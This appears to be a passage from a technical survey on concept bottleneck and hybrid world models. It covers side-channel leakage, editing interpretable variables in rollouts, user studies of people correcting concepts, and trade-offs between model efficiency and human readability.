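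The researchers tested five designs on two datasets. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The concepts are attributes such as blond hair or a beard, and the task is to predict the labels male, young and attractive. These concepts leave out much of what the task requires. In MNIST-Addition, the input is two images of handwritten digits, the concepts are the digits' values, and the task is to predict their sum, so the concepts are sufficient.

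Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even on MNIST-Addition with neural predictors, which didn't need one. With the penalty, the models with neural predictors stopped using the side channel and remained highly accurate. The models with linear predictors could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both, as their inability to compute XOR would suggest. One design that applies learned logic rules should have been able to achieve both but failed to learn suitable rules. It became nearly perfect on both measures after the researchers supplied rules from a decision tree.

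On CelebA, the penalty could work while lowering accuracy only slightly. The most accurate linear model scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Many of the largest weights for predicting "young" belonged to unnamed features before the penalty was added, but afterward the large weights belonged to concepts such as gray hair. These results come from the best settings found for one type of model, so they don't show that a loss as small as 0.19 percentage points is typical.

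Other ways of encouraging models to use their concepts had weaker effects. One is *dropout*, which sets the side channel to zero for randomly chosen batches during training. In Debot and Marra's tests, dropout raised SIS less than the penalty did.

Madsen and colleagues apply dropout to the residual in Steerling and measure the result with the *concept contribution*. For each output score, this is the total size of the contributions from named and unnamed concepts, divided by the total including the residual. If the named concepts contribute 1, the unnamed concepts 8 and the residual 1, the concept contribution is 90%, although only 10% comes from named concepts. They found that it rose as they trained with more computing power, which is evidence that the model relied less on the residual. To know why the model produced a word, however, a person needs the share for the named concepts alone.

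### Concepts that carry extra information

SIS cannot detect overloaded concepts. If a mug's colour is hidden in the second decimal place of the mug concept's probability, the colour information is still present in bottleneck mode. Debot and Marra dealt with this separately by rounding each concept to true or false and by preventing errors in predicting the label from changing the concept predictor during training.

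Without such precautions, the values a model stores for its concepts can carry a surprising amount of other information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (ICLR 2026) that the usual training makes each value predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other things. One of their tests uses Shapes3D, a collection of computer-generated images of a single object in a room. The concepts were the object's colour and size, and the task was to name its shape. They trained separate networks to recover other properties of the scene from the stored values. The table gives the share of uncertainty about each property that the stored values removed, beyond what the true concepts could explain.

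| Model | Wall and floor colour | Orientation | Shapes named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 18.1% | 20.6% | 100.0% |
| Rounds concepts before predicting | 18.4% | 26.6% | 29.7% |
| Minimal bottleneck, weak penalty | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Minimal bottleneck, medium penalty | 0.2% | 0.0% | 32.2% |
| Minimal bottleneck, strong penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.1% |

The standard model predicted every concept correctly and also identified every shape, which it could not have done from colour and size alone. The second row shows roughly how well those concepts predict the shape once rounding removes the extra information. The stored values also revealed the orientation, which the task did not require, so pressure to predict the label does not explain all of the leakage.

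The researchers propose a *minimal* bottleneck to reduce leakage. It penalizes the squared distance between each stored value and a fixed target, such as 3 when a concept is true and −3 when it is false, and adds random noise to the stored value. If every mug produces a value close to 3, that value can carry little information about the mug's colour. With a weak penalty, the model still named every shape even though the measured leakage had almost disappeared. The two leakage columns do not test for information about the shape itself, and the model needs only a little of it to name the shape.

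Removing the extra information reduces accuracy less when the concepts are more informative about the task. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, the strong penalty reduced accuracy at naming species from 77.6% to 73.5% and the accuracy of the concepts from 96.3% to 95.8%.

A long list of concepts makes overloading easier. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that concepts defined by random directions can, with high probability, separate the classes once there are about as many concepts as dimensions in the image representation. Each score is a different random mixture of the same features, and enough mixtures together preserve those features. A predictor that uses hundreds of concept scores can therefore be accurate even if none of them measures the concept it is named after.

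*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for this problem by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so accuracy well above chance must come from other information in the concept values. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but a model that uses continuous concept scores leaked strongly.

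An overseer who chooses the model with the lowest leakage score may pick the one whose concepts matter least to its predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs by how much more their predicted concepts reveal about the label than the true concepts do. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.0523, concept embeddings 0.0982 and a probabilistic version 0.1084. The fourth design scored only 0.0017 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

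Rounding helps, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that some leakage remains, though weaker, even when concepts can only be true or false. For example, a model trained for accuracy could give an unimportant concept the wrong value whenever that signals the right label. Another remedy is to give the predictor the true concepts during training, so that it never learns to use information hidden in the predicted ones. Madsen and colleagues do this for all of Steerling's named concepts at the start of training and less often later, as the model's predictions become more reliable.

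### The dispute over harmless leakage

Critics of leakage argue that if a prediction depends on information outside the named concepts, people cannot reconstruct the reasoning behind it from those concepts. They add that correcting a concept may have unexpected effects, and that the hidden information can include accidental patterns in the training data that fail in new conditions.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that some leakage is necessary whenever the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is in practice. If a model has to recognize reptiles and nobody has labelled "scales", it must either get that information some other way or make mistakes. He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. With X for the input and R for the residual features, the *sufficiency* condition is

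I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

so the residual supplies all the information about the label that the input contains and the concepts lack. The *localization* condition is that whatever a concept reveals about the label stays in the part of the model that changes when someone sets that concept.

The cart's original opaque feature, which tracks the floor's grip, meets both conditions. It adds information that position and speed don't contain. The copied speed z′ violates localization because the readable speed adds no information once the model has z′.

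To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss, L_int, the prediction error when the true concepts replace all the predicted ones. This rewards the model for using the concepts when they are right and for using the residual to supply what they lack. He proves that minimizing L_int achieves sufficiency under certain assumptions. He has no proof for localization, but suggests that it follows because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a concept where it is already represented should be simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

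The main evidence comes from a version of CUB with only 22 concepts for 200 bird species. One model had these concepts plus 500 unnamed features and used the extra training term. A stricter model had only the concepts, and its predictor learned from their true values.

| | Concepts plus 500 features | Concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| Species named correctly | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Quality of concept predictions (100% is perfect) | 93.65% | 93.90% |

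For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the strict and leaky models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, about as many as for two strict models trained from different random starting points (4.45). Without the extra term, the leaky model shared only 2.01 with the strict one. He concludes that the well-trained leaky model uses concepts much as the strict one does, and that critics need to state which measurable kind of interpretability it lacks.

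SIS is one candidate. The five largest weights can match even if 500 smaller ones together decide many of the predictions. The accuracies imply that the leaky model is right about at least 49% of the images that the strict model gets wrong. The two models predict concepts about equally well, so the side channel probably decided most of those cases, and a user couldn't identify which ones from the concept values.

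Much of the dispute depends on what people want from the concepts. Someone who wants an accurate model that also responds to expert advice can reasonably accept benign leakage, but someone who has to approve individual predictions needs to know whether the concepts were responsible for each one. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that a strict model with incomplete concepts cannot fully explain its answers either. But its answers do follow from concepts that a person can check, even when they are wrong. He also accepts that accidental patterns are a legitimate safety concern, but sets them aside because they affect neural networks in general.

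His two conditions are too weak to be a guarantee. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that correcting a concept can make predictions arbitrarily worse even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency very nearly holds.

### What repetition adds

A static classifier uses its side channel once per image. A dynamic model uses it at every step of a rollout, so a small dependence can grow. In the cart example, let the copied speed have its own update rule:

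z′ₜ₊₁ = z′ₜ − a·Δt

Any difference between v and z′ then shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ at each step. After n steps, the starting value of the readable speed has a weight of only (1 − ρ)ⁿ in the predicted speed, and the copy has the rest. With ρ = 0.1:

| Steps | Weight of the readable speed | Weight of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

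The model relies mainly on the readable speed when predicting one step ahead, but mainly on the copy in the opaque features when predicting 20 steps ahead. Suppose the readable speed is correctly 4 m/s, but the copy has drifted to 3 m/s. After 20 steps, the model predicts roughly the speed of a cart that started at 3.1 m/s, so the planner could approve a stop that ends in a collision. A test of how much the model relies on the opaque features therefore has to cover rollouts as long as those the planner uses.

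Opaque features can also store past values of the interpretable variables for later use. For example, a model might have to predict when a door will open, five seconds after someone presses a button, with only "the button is down" and "the door is open" as interpretable variables. By the time the door opens, the button is up again, so the prediction depends entirely on an opaque record of the earlier press. If people press the button at random, that record is statistically independent of the button's current position, and a penalty that compares c and z at the same moment would not detect it. Comparing z with earlier values of c would reveal the record, and adding "time since the last press" as an interpretable variable would make it readable.

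Overloaded concepts create a similar problem. If the mug's probability encodes its colour at one step, the dynamics can copy the colour into z and keep it for the rest of the rollout. Rounding the concepts only where the model predicts rewards would come too late to prevent this.

Designers of a dynamic model want some dependence on z, because memory of unseen conditions is one of the main reasons for having opaque features. Lee and colleagues ran something close to a bottleneck-mode test when they swapped the robot arm's context numbers. The experiment showed that the predictions relied on opaque features, as they should have, but not whether those features also duplicated the joint positions and velocities.

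Direct measurements of leakage in sequential models mostly concern other kinds of information. *Grounding Spatial Relations in a Compact World Model* (2026) examines whether an instruction leaks into a model's representation of the world. If the instruction is to put a ball to the left of a box, the model may take the relation "left of" from the instruction instead of inferring it from the scene. The leak appeared in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, when instructions named such relations, but not in Language-Table, a block-pushing task, where models with and without the goal predicted the next state almost equally well. Control worsened as the goal had more influence on the dynamics. The researchers trained these models themselves because they found no public world model that used language in the required way.

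*CLAW* (2026) measures leakage in world models that learn opaque codes for actions. A code should describe only the action, but it could also contain a picture of what happened next. The test applies a code from one situation to another and checks whether the predictions get worse, which would suggest that the code contains details of the original situation. As with the bird and face classifiers, a low score is ambiguous because it also occurs when the model makes little use of the code. *CLAW* therefore pairs the leakage score with a measure of how strongly the predictions depend on the code.

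Both measurements would suit the Concept Bottleneck World Model. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), the dissertation that introduced it, argues that concepts strongly affected the model's other predictions on the grounds that concept accuracy stayed above 80%. But accuracy does not establish influence, as the cart at ρ = 1 shows. A direct test would fix the residual and the embedding vectors at average values, let the concept probabilities vary, and measure how much the predicted images and rewards change over a full rollout.

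In the neurosymbolic model of Tamassia and colleagues, the rewards depend only on the symbols, so they need no such test. But the model's dynamics don't use the symbols, so every prediction of the agent's position comes through the side channel.

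## Correcting a variable by hand, and how well people do it

People can also change a readable variable. If the cart's speed estimate disagrees with the speedometer, an operator can *intervene* by overwriting the estimate and running the prediction again. In a classifier, an intervention takes one edit and one recalculation. A dynamic model carries its state from step to step, so the person making the edit has more to decide.

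### Editing a rollout

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the time step. It can be the present or a later point in the rollout, as in "suppose the cart has slowed to 2 m/s by the time it reaches the wet patch".
2. Set the interpretable variable c to the chosen value.
3. Decide whether to keep the opaque features z as they are or re-estimate them to fit the new c.
4. Roll forward from the edited state and compare the result with the original rollout.

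On the wet floor, the cart needs 4 m to stop from 4 m/s, and the obstacle is 3 m away. Setting the speed to 2 m/s and leaving z unchanged should cut the stopping distance to 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 m.

The edit fails if z also holds a copy of the old speed and the update rules use the copy. The operator changes the readable speed to 2 m/s, but the copy stays at 4 m/s, so the predicted stopping distance stays at 4 m. If the rules average the two speeds at every quarter-second step, the distance falls only to 3.5 m, so the model still predicts a crash.

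An operator can notice the copy without examining the network by looking at the first few steps of the rollout after an edit. A braking cart on a level floor cannot speed up, but the readable speed rises during the first quarter-second of full braking, from 2 to 2.5 m/s with averaging and from 2 to 3.5 m/s when the rules use only the copy.

In some designs, an edit cannot affect later steps. In the neurosymbolic world model of Tamassia and colleagues, the dynamics don't use the symbols, so overwriting the agent's position changes the predicted reward at that step but nothing afterwards. An edit can also be short-lived because the encoder produces a new estimate when the next camera image arrives, and may repeat the original mistake.

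### A wrong estimate or a different world

An operator might set the speed to 2 m/s because the speedometer shows that the model's estimate is wrong, or to find out what would happen if the cart were slower. The edit to c is the same in both cases, but z needs to be treated differently.

Suppose the cart was travelling at 6 m/s one second ago and has been braking fully since. The model estimates that the cart's speed is now 4 m/s. A loss of 2 m/s in one second implies a wet floor, so z has its wet-floor value. Then the speedometer shows 2 m/s. The cart has therefore lost 4 m/s, which implies a dry floor, so the same mistake made both the speed and z wrong. The table also gives the case in which the model's estimate is too low.

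| Correction to the speed | Floor implied by the old estimate | Stopping distance, z kept | Stopping distance, z re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 to 2 m/s | Wet | 1 m | 0.5 m |
| From 2 to 4 m/s | Dry | 2 m | 4 m |

In the second row, if an operator corrects the speed but keeps z, the model predicts a comfortable stop even though the cart will hit the obstacle.

By contrast, to answer a what-if question, such as whether this cart would have stopped in time at 2 m/s, the operator has to keep the floor as it was. Looking up other occasions when the cart was slow would not answer the question, since the drivers may have slowed down because the floor was wet. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, sets out the standard method, which is to infer the hidden circumstances of what happened, change one thing, and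 roll forward with those circumstances fixed. For example, if someone asks how a different grasp would have moved an object, the object's mass and friction must stay the same.

According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, models that agree about the results of experiments can still disagree about what would have happened in a particular case. The paper recommends reporting a range when this happens, rather than one confident rollout.

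Leakage makes the choice harder. If z holds both the floor's grip and a copy of the speed, keeping all of z preserves the outdated speed, while re-estimating all of it may change the grip. Answering the what-if question correctly requires changing the speed in z and keeping the grip, but nobody has labelled which part of z holds which.

### When a true correction makes the prediction worse

Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a badly calibrated camera makes distances and speeds look 1.5 times too large. The cart is on the wet floor at 4 m/s with an obstacle 3 m away, but the model's state records 6 m/s and 4.5 m. The model calculates a stopping distance of 9 m and correctly predicts a crash. If an operator corrects only the speed, the stopping distance falls to 4 m. The obstacle is still recorded as 4.5 m away, so the model now wrongly predicts a safe stop. Correcting the distance as well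 makes the prediction right again.

Verghese and colleagues studied this problem in October 2026, using classifiers that combine concepts with a residual. They measured the harm from correcting a set of concepts as the average prediction loss afterwards minus the average loss before, with the residual held fixed. All the corrections came from the true labels, so none of the harm was due to human error.

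In simulated data with five known concepts and at least two unlabelled factors, 84% of all possible orders of correction were harmful for models without special training. On the CUB bird photographs, tested with 80 different sets of 50 concepts and 512 random orders of correction, these models were worse on average even after all 50 concepts had been corrected.

Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, which rewards accuracy when every concept is correct, removed the harm that remained after all the concepts had been corrected. But in 91.2% of the correction orders, predictions still became worse than the uncorrected ones at some point before then. An overseer with 50 concepts to check will usually stop after a few, so accuracy after partial correction matters more in practice than accuracy after full correction.

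Verghese and colleagues therefore add a second term. During training, they pick a random set S of corrected concepts and one further concept i, and penalize any rise in the loss L when i is corrected too:

max(0, L(S and i corrected) − L(S corrected))

This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%. The average size of the worst rise fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004, and species accuracy stayed at about 78%. More than half of the orders still count as harmful because the definition includes any rise, however small.

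Corrections did more harm when the concept list left out more of what the task required. The researchers attribute this to the predictor being trained on concepts and residual features that occur together, whereas a correction creates a combination that may never have appeared in training.

Average accuracy can also rise while some correct predictions become wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test on CUB in which a program strengthened the concepts that each image's labels listed as present. Accuracy rose from 76.46% to 83.16%. The edits corrected 60.67% of the errors (about 830 images) but made 9.92% of the correct predictions wrong (about 440 images). On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, the edits corrected 41.08% of the errors and made 2.67% of the correct predictions wrong.

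### Letting a correction spread

The alternative to holding the residual fixed is to update it along with the concepts. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, also from October 2026, do this by estimating how concepts and residual features vary together. For the cart's speed v and its opaque copy z′, the update would be

new z′ = old z′ + [cov(v, z′) / var(v)] · (new v − old v)

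where var(v) measures the uncertainty in the speed and cov(v, z′) measures how far errors in the two go together. If the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.9, changing v from 4 to 2 m/s moves the copy from 4 to 2.2 m/s. A model that relies entirely on the copy would then predict a stopping distance of 1.2 m, close to the correct 1 m. Engineers have long used the same calculation in the Kalman filter, which updates unmeasured state variables when a measurement arrives.

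Marcou and colleagues also built image classifiers. A network estimates the variances and covariances separately for each image, and correcting one concept also changes related concepts and the residual. They tested the design on CUB and on AwA2, a collection of animal photographs. To make the concept lists incomplete, they cut CUB's from 112 concepts to 22 and AwA2's from 85 to 9. The table gives accuracy with the shortened lists before any corrections.

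| Model | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Concepts only, corrections spread between them | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Concept embeddings | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Concepts and 20 residual features, corrections spread to both | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 64.8% | 92.5% |

On CUB, correcting all 22 concepts raised the new model's accuracy above 90%. A linear classifier given only the true concepts reached 84.9%, so the new model was also using information in its residual. The new model did better than concept embeddings when only a few concepts were corrected, which makes it suitable for overseers with little time.

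The new model's training includes a version of Espinosa Zarlenga's term, which greatly affected how the model responded to corrections. With 500 residual features, correcting more and more concepts barely changed accuracy without the term, but with it the model responded about as strongly as it did with 20 features. The main experiments don't include a version with the same residual but no spreading, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from spreading.

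Spreading a change to correlated variables suits corrections of wrong estimates better than what-if questions, because a covariance measures how variables vary together, whatever the reason. If slow carts are usually on wet floors, lowering the speed in a what-if question could make the model treat the floor as wetter. Spreading can also introduce errors. On AwA2, the first few corrections made the concept predictions slightly worse overall before further corrections improved them.

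### Removing a misleading cue

People can also use readable variables to change how an agent makes decisions in general. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes game-playing agents called Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. A SCoBot starts with a list of objects and their positions, calculates relations such as distance and speed, and uses a decision tree to choose an action. It has no residual, and it is a policy, which maps the current situation to an action, rather than a world model.

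One of the games was Pong, in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. When the researchers read a trained agent's decision tree, they found that it chose its moves based on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball after a short delay, and the vertical positions of the two have a correlation of 99.6%. The opponent's paddle was therefore a reliable guide to the ball's height as long as the opponent behaved as usual.

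To check, the researchers hid the opponent but let it keep playing. The agent's score fell to about the level of random play, as did the scores of ordinary deep-learning agents. Heat maps of the parts of the screen that mattered to the deep-learning agents had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible.

The remedy was to delete the opponent from the list of objects the agent could use.

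| Agent | Normal game | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Original SCoBot | 17.2 | About random level |
| SCoBot without access to the opponent's position | 17.5 | Still able to play |
| Random play | −20.7 | |

The scores in the normal game are almost identical, so nobody could have found the fault from them. The researchers worked out what to test by reading the tree.

Deleting the object works so well because a SCoBot has no other source of information. In a hybrid model, the opponent's position could remain in z after someone removed the named variable. The conditions were also favourable because the list of objects came from the game's memory almost without error.

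The researchers chose the changes themselves and did not test whether other people could do the same. Some of their changes did not work as intended. In Skiing, they first added a reward for being close to the two flags of the next gate, and the agent learned to stop between them. They fixed this by adding a reward for speed. In Boxing, agents given a human-selected list of concepts scored 69.0 on average, compared with 97.1 for agents given the full list.

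### What people do with the controls

The classifier tests above took their corrections from labels, but a human overseer has to notice that something is wrong, choose the right variable and enter the right value. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this with 705 people in two studies, reported in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 distinguished two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest".

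Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. Depending on their group, people got no help, saw only the model's answer, saw the answer with six concepts, or saw the answer with six concepts they could change.

| Help given | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
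| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answer. Adding concepts, or letting people edit them, made no statistically significant difference to overall accuracy, although in the sparrow study only the groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people with no help. Concepts did help people resist wrong answers about emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw concepts they couldn't edit were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

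The people who could edit were fairly good at choosing what to edit, but they missed most errors. They changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones in the email study, and 33% and 5% in the sparrow study. Right concepts usually outnumber wrong ones, so people editing at these rates can still make more bad edits than good ones. This happens when fewer than about 29% of the email concepts, or 13% of the sparrow concepts, start out wrong. People may have made some of the changes just to see how the model responded.

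About a third of the people in each editing group never changed anything. When Bogani and colleagues left them out, accuracy in the sparrow group rose to 86%, significantly higher than with the model's answer alone. The people who used the controls may have been more careful, but leaving out the non-users made no such difference in the email study. A striped chest is easier to verify than "time pressure" in an email, which is partly a matter of opinion.

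Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) ran two smaller studies, reported in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. In one, 12 people trained in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions from images. In the other, 104 people played blackjack. Seven of the dermatology group changed concepts, as did 23 of the 52 blackjack players who were able to change them. Changing concepts did not significantly improve people's accuracy in either study. In the dermatology group, accuracy was 78.6% among those who made changes and 78.0% among those who did not.

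Only 14 of the 93 edits in the skin study changed the model's diagnosis, and only 29 of the 243 in blackjack changed its suggested move. In most cases the edited concepts were closer to the truth, yet the model's own accuracy fell in the skin study and with the better of the two blackjack models. It rose with the worse blackjack model, which made more mistakes for people to correct. Nearly half of the edits in the skin study were exploratory by the researchers' definition, so some of the fall in accuracy there reflects people trying things out.

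*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when other evidence should raise doubts. On images where nobody changed a concept, the dermatology group agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although the model was right about only 70% of the images in the study. Where people made changes, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people who made no changes trusted the model too much, though people may also have left the concepts alone when the diagnosis looked right.

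Showing people more of a model can make its mistakes harder to catch. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Some people saw how the formula worked and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups. In the first experiment, the last two of twelve apartments were unusual, such as a flat with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the formula's price was badly wrong.

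People who saw a formula with only two inputs were better at predicting its output. But people who saw the model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. This disadvantage did not appear in the third experiment, where people made their own estimate before seeing the model's. In the fourth, it disappeared when a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual.

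Being able to change a model's output seems to affect people's willingness to use it more than seeing how it works does. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people forecast bicycle rentals. They were more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts, even by a limited amount, while graphs of how it worked made no significant difference. Of the 68 people who forecast more accurately than the model, 67 had access to its predictions. Willingness to use a model helps with oversight only if people also notice when the model is wrong.

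None of these studies tests a hybrid dynamic model. The blackjack games lasted several moves, but the model evaluated one table of cards at a time. Bogani and colleagues also describe a 2023 study in which concept-based explanations helped people improve at two games that required a series of decisions. That study had only 15 people per group, and participants could not change the concepts.

An operator editing a rollout would face all the difficulties of these tasks, and would also have to decide whether to keep z. An interface could make that decision easier by offering separate controls for "this estimate is wrong" and "what if this were different". It might also help to ask operators for their own prediction first and to flag unusual states, as similar measures seemed to help in the apartment experiments. Researchers would need to test these measures with rollouts, where a bad edit may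 look harmless for the first few steps.

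## What is lost when a model is made readable

Better training or a better interface could improve many of the results so far, but readability may still have a drawback that no design can avoid. A state summarizes the past, so it leaves things out, and a summary that suits a person may not suit the agent that plans with it.

### One state, three uses

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* proposes judging a state by whether it is *sufficient*, meaning that it keeps the information its purpose requires. Keeping more information is not always better, because irrelevant detail uses up limited capacity.

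Suppose the cart works in a warehouse. It carries a sealed box, and its camera saw what went in before the lid closed. A ceiling light is flickering, and something is blocking the aisle ahead. The cart earns a reward for stopping in time and for delivering the contents unbroken. Whether the state needs a given fact depends on its purpose:

| Fact | To predict camera images | To choose how hard to brake | To let a supervisor check the plan |
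|---|---|---|---|
| The rhythm of the flickering light | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Whether the box holds glass or sand | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Whether the obstacle is a person or a crate | Needed | Not needed | Needed |

Suppose a cart carries a closed box of either glass or something sturdier, and the obstacle ahead is either a person or a crate. The box looks and weighs the same with either load, so its contents don't affect future images, but glass calls for gentler braking. The cart has room to stop, and the best way to brake is the same for a person and a crate, so a state built only for choosing actions can treat them as the same obstacle. A supervisor might not want the cart to approach a person at all, but the reward doesn't include that preference.

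In reinforcement learning, Q\*(h, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a after history h and then acts optimally. Two histories can lead to identical predictions of every future image and still have different values of Q\*. MuZero's training signal comes from rewards and choices of moves, so training does not push its state to keep information that affects neither.

A model trained only to predict recorded events can learn which events occur together without learning what would happen if someone acted differently. The glucose models that ranked the effects of food incorrectly had this problem.

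A *belief state* gives the probability of every possible condition of the world, based on everything observed so far. If it is exact and the rules of the world are known, it is in principle enough both to predict observations and to choose the best action under any reward that depends on the world's condition. But a world described by 20 yes-or-no facts has more than a million possible conditions, and the belief state must include a probability for each.

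The six purposes in *Latent State Design* do not include human checking, which adds a different kind of requirement. Whether a state is sufficient depends only on the information it contains, and any reversible scrambling preserves that information. A model could replace the cart's position x and speed v with x + 2v and x − v. It would predict and plan exactly as well, because x and v can be recovered from the new pair, but a supervisor who didn't know the formula couldn't read the position or speed. For a person to check a state, it must contain the right information, have a known translation into familiar terms, and have few enough items to take in.

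### Shrinking a world without changing the agent's experience

Developers may want to test an AI agent in a simulated world before they deploy it, but accurate simulations take a lot of computation. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies how far a tester can shrink the simulation without the agent being able to detect the difference. The title refers to a thought experiment in which a computer feeds signals to a brain in a vat, which cannot tell that its world is artificial.

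An agent knows the world only through its actions and their outcomes. Rosas and colleagues define the *interface* as the probability of each sequence of outcomes given each sequence of actions. No agent, however intelligent, can distinguish two world models that have the same interface. The tester can therefore compare all the models that share an interface and choose one to suit the purpose of the test.

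In one example, a robot can move the top card of a deck to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only the top card's colour. A model that tracks the order of all 13 cards needs 13! states, or about 6.2 billion.

One way to shrink the model is *bisimulation*, which merges states that behave alike. Two states can merge if, for every action, they give each outcome with the same probability and lead to the same merged groups with the same probability. Suppose seven cards are red and six are black. Any two decks with the same pattern of colours behave alike for this robot, so the number of states falls to

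13! / (7! × 6!) = 1,716

The small model leaves the robot's experience unchanged but drops the identities of the cards, so a supervisor cannot use it to tell when the ace of spades is on top. The supervisor can fix this by adding "the top card is the ace of spades" to the outcomes that the model must reproduce. Each colour pattern then splits into six, one for each black card that could be the ace, which makes 10,296 states. Adding the name of every card would bring back all 6.2 billion states. Bisimulation preserves only the listed outcomes, so the list has to include whatever people want to check.

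Rosas and colleagues also describe a model based on the information available to the robot. During the first pass through the deck after a shuffle, the robot can predict the next colour by counting the red and black cards it has seen. After three red and two black, for example, four of the remaining eight cards are red, so the chance of red is one half. These counts require at most about 13², or 169, states. The same cards repeat after 13 moves, so predicting further ahead also requires the order in which the colours appeared.

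Merging all histories that lead to the same predictions gives the general version of this idea, called the *ε-transducer*. The paper proves that it is the smallest of all models of an interface that keep only information from the past in their state, and that every other such model can be reduced to it. It therefore captures the most an agent could learn about its world through that interface, which is useful to a tester who wants to know what the agent might have worked out.

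### What "interpretable" means in the theorem

*AI in a vat* describes a fundamental trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. It arises because bisimulation doesn't always find the smallest possible model.

Suppose a robot can set two lamps to any combination of on and off, and can then look at one of them. Looking switches both lamps off, so the robot never sees the two together. The lamps have four states, and no two behave alike, so bisimulation cannot merge any of them. Yet for this robot, one state is a combination of the other three:

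both on = (only the first on) + (only the second on) − (both off)

The chance of finding the first lamp lit is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the chance for the second lamp is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, both of which are correct. A model with three states can therefore reproduce everything the robot might see, if it is allowed to give those states the "probabilities" 1, 1 and −1.

With ordinary probabilities, three states are not enough. Each state gives each of the two lamps a probability of being lit, and those two probabilities are the coordinates of a point in a square. Mixtures of three points fill at most a triangle, which cannot contain all four corners of the square.

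Rosas and colleagues call models that allow negative values *generalised transducers*. They prove that whenever the states of a finite model are redundant in this way, a generalised transducer can reproduce the interface with fewer states. But nobody can run such a model by drawing a state at random and following it, because an event cannot have a probability of −1. When both lamps are on, the three-state model isn't in any of its three states, which makes it "uninterpretable" in the paper's sense.

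That meaning has little to do with whether people understand the states. The randomly sampled part of Dreamer's state has ordinary probabilities, so it avoids this problem, although nobody has defined what its variables represent. The theorem therefore does not prove that a model people can read must be larger or less accurate than an unreadable one. The deck of cards is better evidence that human readability makes a model less efficient, and how much less depends on how many facts people ask for. In both examples, "efficient" refers to the number of states in a model that reproduces the interface exactly. Learned models only approximate the world, and the computation they need depends on much besides the number of states.

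The paper also calls a model "interpretable" if it can run backwards, so that a tester can start from a bad outcome and trace what led to it. The deck is not interpretable in this sense because the robot can shuffle it. It would be if the robot could only move cards from top to bottom or from bottom to top, since each of those moves can be undone. The smallest model, the one that shows what an agent could know, and the one that runs backwards may be three different models, so a tester has to decide which property matters most.

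### Who should supply the concepts

Nobody has a complete list of the things in the world, as we do for a deck of cards. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers should stop building simple ideas of space, objects, other agents and symmetry into AI systems, because "their complexity is endless", and should build in only general methods that can discover such structure. Designers of hybrid models often choose variables from these same categories.

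Sutton bases his case on the history of AI. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) quotes his description of a pattern in that history. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which helps at first but later holds back progress. Eventually a breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that uses more computation for search and learning.

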